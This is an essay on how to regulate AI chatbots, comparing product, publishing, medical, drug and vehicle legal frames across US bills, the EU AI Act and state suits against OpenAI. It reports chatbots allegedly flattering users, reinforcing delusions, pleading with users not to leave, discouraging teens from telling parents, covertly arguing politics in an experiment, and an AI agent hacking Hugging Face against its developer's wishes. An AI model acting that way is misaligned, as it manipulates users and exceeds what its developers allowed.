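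Colorado's chatbot bill became law on May 29, 2026, and takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Fox and Shah, 2026, *Colorado's New Chatbot Law May Be Defined By Its Carveouts*). Colorado Senate Democrats' *Bills to Establish Guardrails for AI Chatbots, AI in Healthcare Pass Committee* says the bill would require companies to tell minors that a chatbot is not human and forbid rewards that encourage them to keep using it. In *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, Google recommends similar measures for federal law, along with protocols for questions about self-harm. The proposals may overlap because of lobbying, or just because hardly anyone opposes these measures.

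Some people wanted much stronger laws. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance feared that weak ones would let legislators feel "they fixed the problem" while children remained unprotected. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition pointed out that if only the attorney general can enforce a law, the office may lack the staff or money to do it. In Colorado, Cynthia Montoya, the mother of Juliana Peralta, who died at 13, fought the bill even though a supporter of tougher language had invoked Juliana's death, according to the Miami Herald.

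A stricter bill from the California Legislature, *AB 1064* (2025), would have kept companion chatbots from children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of specified harmful behavior, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom vetoed it, writing that it might unintentionally ban children from using such chatbots entirely. His concern was reasonable, because nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose chatbot will never produce a harmful reply, just as the FDA could not find that cigarettes were safe. Adam's Law avoids this problem by requiring reasonable measures instead of a guarantee.

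Privacy advocates have offered legislators another model, EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill*, which compares chatbots to a charger that starts a fire and an airbag that fails to open, and calls them "products, not people". It is meant to protect all users, not only children. Here the frame probably did influence whom the bill covers, since a manufacturer is responsible for injuries to adults too, while a law modeled on age limits for alcohol naturally focuses on minors.

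Google's federal plan also affects which harms count, according to Tech Policy Press's *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*. The plan proposes a special regulator for the most advanced models, which could threaten national security or public safety, and leaves other harms largely to existing law. The article calls this an attempt to set priorities "by classification". The plan would leave injured users to face the difficulties of product and publishing law, though Google may sincerely think that existing law is adequate for ordinary harms.

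### The bills in Congress

Congress has considered several approaches but enacted none. The GUARD Act, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in October 2025, would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors and require them to verify users' ages. The bill treats AI companions much as the law treats alcohol. Before a committee session on the bill on April 30, 2026, bereaved parents urged senators to pass tough protections, according to Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026).

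The CHATBOT Act, from Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, would give parents "family accounts" through which they could set time limits, adjust privacy settings and turn off rewards and notifications. Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026) calls the bill an early test of whether Congress can write chatbot rules that survive First Amendment challenges. ITIF considers the bill flawed but likes its emphasis on parents.

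EFF accepts that Congress should examine how minors use AI but objects to a "one-size-fits-all mandate" for teenagers (Mullin, 2026, *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*). Parents who trust a 17-year-old to use a chatbot alone may not want the government to decide how their family handles it. A gay teenager with hostile parents may also need information that those parents would block. The Supreme Court recognized in the violent video games case that minors have speech rights of their own.

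Adam's Law addresses part of this objection. A company doesn't have to notify a parent if doing so could put the child at risk of serious harm, and the chatbot can still provide age-appropriate information about abuse. Parents can turn off access completely only for children under 16. But even a responsible teenager remains subject to the two-hour limit until 18 if their parents never link an account.

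Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced the SAFE KIDS Act on June 23, 2026. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes it as a federal framework for safety, privacy and parental control, prompted partly by children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support. The AI LEAD Act is the main bill that would place chatbots in an existing legal category, by classifying AI systems as products.

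The House passed its own package of online safety bills in June 2026, but several senators called it "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. In August a Senate committee advanced four proposals on addictive design and AI chatbots. Hagen (2026), in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, reports that the committee unanimously approved one of them, the Kids Online Safety Act, and sent it to the full Senate. The two chambers would still have to agree on a text.

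By mid-November none of these bills was law, and senators were hoping to add online safety measures to the annual defense bill (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*). Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends on January 3, 2027, will have to be reintroduced.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union adopted a general law on AI, the AI Act, in 2024, before any American state regulated companion chatbots. The Act is mainly a product-safety law that sorts AI systems by risk and applies when a company puts one on the market. The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks, keep technical documentation, and check that the system complies before attaching the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods. Legislators then added disclosure duties and bans on certain practices, neither of which has much to do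 with product safety.

A general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT is usually not high-risk. It could become high-risk if a company offered it for a listed use, such as screening job applicants, or built it into a medical device that needs outside review. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 for most listed uses and August 2028 for products such as medical devices. The delay would make little difference to someone who talks to ChatGPT at home.

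Other parts of the act do apply to ChatGPT. Since August 2, 2026, companies have had to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. Makers of general-purpose models have had to document them since August 2025, although they have until August 2027 to document models that were on the market before then. Makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

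The ban on manipulation, in force since February 2, 2025, may be the most useful rule for users who become dependent. It covers AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban protects people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or their social or economic situation. The Commission's guidelines count psychological harm as well as physical injury.

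Proving a violation would still be difficult. Suppose a companion chatbot begs its user not to leave whenever he tries to end a conversation. The chatbot may have manipulated him into staying ten more minutes, but that harm isn't significant. If this happens every night for a year and he loses his job, the harm is significant, but a regulator would have to show that the pleading caused it rather than, for example, an existing illness. The maximum fine for breaking the ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. The user could complain to a regulator, but the act gives him no right to damages, so he would have to seek them under another law, such as the product liability directive.

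### Enforcement so far

The most prominent state lawsuits rely on state consumer protection laws, as the states that sued Meta did, rather than on the new chatbot statutes. On October 14, 2026, eight attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI under these laws, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They accuse the company of endangering children and misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety. They also allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to imitate compassion, and that it can reinforce delusions and give dangerous medical advice. OpenAI said it already had parental controls, break reminders and other protections for minors.

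Consumer protection law lets a state act without waiting for its legislature to define a chatbot, and it covers adults. It also allows broad demands. Some of the suits seek changes to ChatGPT and also restrictions on the development of self-improving AI unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. Judges may question whether those restrictions are relevant to a claim that a chatbot misled consumers.

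It is too early to measure what the chatbot statutes have achieved. California's first reports on crisis referrals aren't due until July 2027, and the stricter laws have not taken effect. Companies have changed their behavior, but the statutes are only one possible reason. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended conversations to minors in November 2025, weeks before California's first law took effect. By then it was also facing lawsuits from bereaved families, and Hawley had just proposed a national ban.

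## Which harms each frame covers and which none does

The new chatbot statutes mostly protect children and people at risk of suicide, so older law still has to cover many other harms. The table compares the five frames on all seven harms. Each cell lists the duty, who enforces it, and the remedy. The medical device column applies only to chatbots with a medical purpose. The drug and vehicle columns are hypothetical, because a legislature would first have to extend such rules to chatbots.

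| Harm | Product | Publisher | Medical device | Drug | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide or self-harm | Safe design and warnings; the family sues; damages | None in most cases | Tests before sale, injury reports; FDA; recall | Trials before sale, side-effect reports; FDA; withdrawal | Safety standards, incident reports; safety agency; recall |
| Emotional dependence | Safe design; the user sues; damages, often only for physical injury or diagnosed illness | None | Tests before sale; FDA; recall | Age and dose limits, warnings; regulator; fines | None |
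| Wrong medical advice | Safe design; the user sues; damages, unless the advice counts as ideas | None in most cases | Tests before sale, injury reports; FDA; recall | Trials before sale; FDA; withdrawal | Incident reports; safety agency; recall |
| False statement about a named person | None | Care over facts; the person sues; damages | None | None | None |
| Help to an attacker | Safe design; victims sue; damages | No intentional help with crime; victims sue; damages | None in practice | No further service to a user who threatens others; victims sue; damages | No access for a user known to be dangerous; victims sue; damages |
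| Small shifts of opinion | None | None | None | None | None |
| Collection of intimate data | None | No publication of private facts; the user sues; damages | Protection against hackers; FDA; refusal of authorization | None | None for conversations |

The choice of frame matters most for false statements about a named person, because only publishing law gives that person a claim. For suicide, four frames impose some duty, so the choice affects who acts and when more than whether anyone acts. The choice makes no difference for shifts in opinion.

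A row with more entries doesn't necessarily mean better protection. Someone whom a chatbot falsely calls a criminal has only one kind of claim, but courts have centuries of experience with it. A shooting victim has four kinds, but two are hypothetical and OpenAI disputes the other two.

The remedy depends largely on the enforcer. Lawsuits can win people money and agencies can keep a dangerous chatbot off the market, but no entry in the table offers both. This is a good reason to combine frames, though they don't always combine well.

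The five frames cover the last two harms poorly, for different reasons. No one can prove an injury from a small shift in opinion. The collection of intimate data is easy to prove, but none of the frames limits what a company may learn about its customers.

### Small shifts of opinion

Chatbots are very persuasive when they openly argue for something. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, exchanged text messages with an AI or a person who argued for it, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

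Elite debaters, who had researched the issues in advance, raised support by 8.3 points more than the control conversation. The AI beat them by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. Debaters who then spent about eight hours studying the AI's methods still trailed it. The AI's lead disappeared only when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a debater.

The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much information it supplies, about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed down. The claims didn't have to be true, and Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between how many of a persuader's claims were inaccurate and whether participants thought the persuader had made things up.

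In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person, more than three times as much as canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity did. Among participants in the first three experiments who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Everyone in those conversations had agreed to discuss a set topic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot steers people during ordinary use. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly chose some participants for covert persuasion. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot argued against these participants'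 views of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation.

The remaining participants used the same chatbot without that instruction. At the end, some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income. The last column of the table treats a $1,500 monthly payment as if it were on the ballot.

| Kind of persuasion | Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | Shift in votes, with 95% confidence interval |
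|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks, covert | 0.034 | 1 point (−1.6 to 3.7) |
| One conversation, open | 0.36 | 21 points (16.9 to 24.9) |

The covert effect on attitudes was barely statistically significant, and the one-point shift in votes could easily be zero. One reason the effects were small is that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of basic income, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40% never saw a mention. But people who received an argument also moved only slightly, probably because a passing remark is much less persuasive than a sustained case.

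A determined company's chatbot might be more persuasive. Velez and colleagues gave theirs restrained instructions and didn't train it to persuade. But they also chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views and paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. The covert group also found the chatbot slightly more biased and was less willing to keep using it, so a company that tried this might lose customers.

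Suppose a company covertly tried to persuade 20 million voters and the one-point estimate was correct. It would change 200,000 votes, enough to decide a close referendum. But the chance that it had changed any given voter's vote would be only about 1%, so no voter could show that the chatbot had probably changed theirs. Even after the open conversation, the chance would be only about one in five. Lawsuits by voters would fail whatever legal category the chatbot was in, so any useful duty has to be enforceable without an identifiable victim.

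Several state laws require a chatbot to remind users that it is a machine, but this would probably do little to reduce its political persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labeling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive. A ban on political persuasion by chatbots would go too far, since users may want a chatbot to argue with them, and it would probably violate the First Amendment.

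A more promising duty would require companies to disclose any instruction to favor a political position and to let independent auditors check. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so auditors could ask the same questions repeatedly and look for changes. A regulator could then fine a company for a hidden instruction without proving that it changed anyone's vote.

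Crude attempts to slant a chatbot's answers would be easy to catch. In May 2025, for example, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball. But the chatbot in the experiment argued for basic income with people who opposed it and against it with people who supported it, so an auditor who averaged its answers might have found no slant. To detect this, auditors would need test accounts with political opinions and a history of conversations.

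### Intimate data

Privacy law regulates what companies do with information, so the same rules can apply to a bank, a game or a chatbot. Nobody has to decide whether a chatbot is more like a bank or a game. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* likewise points out that existing law in general has no exemption for AI.

In the United States, the protection depends on the user's age and state. The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act covers children under 13. A company that knows it is collecting their data must tell their parents, get the parents' consent, and let them see the data. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI knows younger children can register with a false date of birth, and that it collects data from people without accounts before they have seen any terms of service. Sewell Setzer, at 14, was too old to be covered by this law.

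Federal health privacy law applies to doctors, hospitals, insurers and their contractors, but generally not to a chatbot company that a patient confides in directly. About 20 states have general privacy laws, which typically let residents see their data, delete it and opt out of its sale. Most of these laws leave enforcement to the state attorney general.

European law goes further. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a company needs a legal basis for using personal data, and for information about health or sex life this usually means explicit consent. People can also claim compensation. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined the company behind the companion chatbot Replika €5 million, partly because it lacked a legal basis for using people's data.

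Privacy law is weakest when the user wants the chatbot to have the information. Suppose a man tells a chatbot about his divorce. Privacy law may stop the company from selling the story to advertisers, but it offers him much less protection if the chatbot mentions the divorce every evening to keep him talking, because he agreed to let it remember. Florida similarly alleges that ChatGPT's memory, which was on by default, simulates a personal connection and draws users in further.

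Car law suggests one improvement to how chat logs are handled. Since 2015 a federal law has treated the data in a car's crash recorder as the property of the car's owner or lessee. If chat logs belonged to users, and to their estates after death, a company would find it harder to withhold them from a bereaved parent by calling them trade secrets, as Megan Garcia says Character.AI did.

### Suits over safety claims

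Consumer protection law also lets states avoid the question of what a chatbot is, because they can sue a company for making false claims about its chatbot's safety. According to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*, other states could adapt Kentucky's complaint against Character.AI to their own consumer protection and privacy laws.

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1, 2026. Florida law treats a statement, omission or practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to their detriment. The law covers any good or service, "whether tangible or intangible", so OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT isn't a product is no defense to a deception claim.

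One of the statements Florida objects to is "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". The state has to show that the statement was likely to mislead parents, but not that ChatGPT caused any particular death. A court can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation if OpenAI knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive.

Florida's complaint alleges more than deception. Its ten counts include negligence and strict liability, for which Florida calls ChatGPT a product. Florida also accuses OpenAI of unfair practices, a claim that requires a substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. This standard is close to the risk-utility test in product law, so a court would still have to examine ChatGPT's design.

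Another count, public nuisance, lets a state sue over harm to public health without naming individual victims. This makes it attractive for harms spread across many people, but courts have been wary of it. Oklahoma's Supreme Court, for example, rejected a public nuisance claim against an opioid manufacturer in 2021.

A federal judge sent Florida's case back to state court in September 2026 (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The eight states that sued OpenAI on October 14 also chose their own courts. They share the same lawyers, and their complaints contain large identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, and secondarily of collecting children's data without proper consent.

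The states support the main charge with a wide range of evidence, including the 12+ and 13+ age ratings OpenAI gave its app and the company's unfulfilled pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research. Iowa adds a count over testing autonomous agents. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

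OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and Fortune notes that the states' allegations may all concern earlier events. That could weaken the case for a court order, though not necessarily for penalties. Common Sense Media said in October that some of the new protections didn't work as intended.

The main weakness of a deception claim is that a company can comply by changing what it says. *Stop calling it safe*, the headline of Stan's report (2026) on Florida's request for a temporary order, describes a remedy that would leave the chatbot unchanged. Saying nothing about safety wouldn't always be enough to comply, because Florida law also covers misleading omissions. But courts often dismiss vague promises as ordinary sales talk, and a statement that safety is "core to our mission" is much harder to prove false than one about what the default settings do.

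Deception law also offers little to people who never used the chatbot. Someone whom ChatGPT falsely accuses of a crime did not rely on OpenAI's safety claims, and neither did the people shot in Tallahassee.

It could help with shifts of opinion, however. If a company advertised its chatbot as politically neutral while instructing it to argue for a policy, the advertisement would be false, and a state wouldn't have to show that any voter had changed their mind. This would work only against companies that had promised neutrality or whose silence a court considered misleading.

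### When frames conflict

Approval under one frame can prevent lawsuits under another. The FDA's strictest review of a medical device blocks most claims that its design was defective, but drug approval blocks fewer claims. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician lost her arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug. The Supreme Court let her keep the damages she had won over the drug's warnings, even though the FDA had approved the label.

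For cars, whether federal regulation bars a lawsuit depends on the safety standard. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that a car should have had an airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint. A legislature that required approval for chatbots could say that approval doesn't bar lawsuits, but that might not be enough, since the injured driver in *Geier* lost even though the car safety law had a clause preserving ordinary liability.

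A duty to watch for dangerous users conflicts with users' privacy. In its complaint, Florida blames OpenAI both for helping mass shooters and for collecting intimate information about people's health and relationships. The company would have to analyze that kind of information to recognize a future attacker. Florida also wants better age checks, which may require users to provide more personal data.

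Liability can make this conflict worse. If a company is responsible only for dangers it knows about, it has a reason not to look, and it can use a promise not to read people's conversations as a respectable excuse. A law could reduce the problem by requiring companies to check for specified dangers and forbidding them to use the results for advertising or training. It could also require them to delete identity documents after checking a user's age. Users would still have less privacy than if nobody checked.

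Evidence for one frame can sometimes support another. Florida alleges that OpenAI's social media posts promoted ChatGPT as a way to manage one's healthcare. If they did, the posts could support a deception claim and also help the FDA argue that OpenAI intends ChatGPT for medical use.

### A different category for each use

Regulators could avoid choosing a single frame by applying different rules to different uses. Medical rules would apply when a chatbot interprets symptoms, and publishing rules would apply when it writes about a named person.

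This would help the woman whose general-purpose chatbot told her to stop taking her antidepressant. The maker would have to test the chatbot's medication advice and report injuries regardless of the use it had intended, even if the chatbot also wrote emails. But a conversation can move from an email to an antidepressant in one message, so the company would need software to detect the change. It might find it cheaper to refuse all health questions, which would hurt people who have no doctor to ask.

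*The Digital Gorilla* criticizes the EU's AI Act for sorting systems by use, because regulators then tend to examine an AI system only after its makers have decided how to build it. The antidepressant example partly supports this criticism. A model's tendency to agree with its users comes from its training and can affect medical advice, legal advice and companionship. Separate regulators might each find this fault but lack the power to make the company retrain the model.

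### A duty of loyalty

Doctors and lawyers must act in the interests of the people who rely on them. Matthijs Maas's review for LawAI mentions proposals for "AI loyalty", which would apply similar duties to AI advisers. The law professor Jack Balkin has made a related proposal to treat companies that hold people's personal data as "information fiduciaries".

A duty of loyalty would protect the divorced man where privacy law does not. He agreed to let the chatbot remember his divorce, but an adviser with that duty may not use a client's secrets to keep the client paying or talking. The usual remedies also suit his case, because courts can make a disloyal adviser give up the profits even if the client can't prove a financial loss.

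In 2019 the law professors Lina Khan and David Pozen objected that Balkin's proposal would give companies conflicting duties, since their directors already have duties to shareholders who profit from users' data and attention. The objection is serious for a company that earns more the longer people talk to its chatbot, but less so for one that charges a flat subscription. It can also be hard to say what loyalty requires. A lonely widow may sincerely want to talk to a chatbot every night, and a loyal friend might encourage her or suggest that she call her sister. And because the company owes the duty to the user, it doesn't protect anyone else the chatbot defames.

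### A new category for AI

*The Digital Gorilla* proposes to treat some advanced AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. It claims that these systems now exercise power themselves, including power over what people know and which stories they believe, but it doesn't argue that AI is conscious or should have the rights of a person. It would divide authority among the four actors through checks and balances, much as a federal constitution divides it among branches and levels of government.

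Treating AI systems as a new category of actor describes small shifts of opinion better than any of the five frames. *The Digital Gorilla* points out that rules based on individual rights struggle with effects on public knowledge as a whole, which is why no single voter has a case. But in the experiment on covert persuasion, the chatbot argued about basic income because researchers had told it to. If a company did the same, calling the chatbot an actor could distract attention from the people who wrote the instructions. The new category makes more sense for an AI agent that acts against its developer's wishes, such as the one that hacked Hugging Face. Even then, an AI system has no money, so someone else would have to pay the victim.

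### Handling analogies with care

Maas recommends improving how officials choose analogies instead of searching for the correct one. He suggests asking which features of AI a metaphor emphasizes, which it hides, what other metaphors are available, and what each would mean for the powers of existing institutions.

These questions work well for false statements about a named person. An official who thinks of a chatbot as a product will look for defects that injure its users. Asking what this metaphor hides should lead the official to consider people who have never used the chatbot. Asking for other metaphors should suggest comparing the chatbot to a publisher, and the law on publishers protects those people's reputations.

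Maas also warns that a legal definition can stop serving its purpose when technology changes. The LawAI review gives the example of the Outer Space Treaty, which banned nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union later developed a weapon that traveled through space without technically entering orbit. A law on "companion chatbots" could have the same problem if people became attached to AI agents that book their travel and answer their mail.

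Maas's questions are less useful for shifts of opinion and intimate data, because an official could work through all five metaphors without finding a suitable duty. It would be better to ask who could prevent those harms before asking what a chatbot is like.
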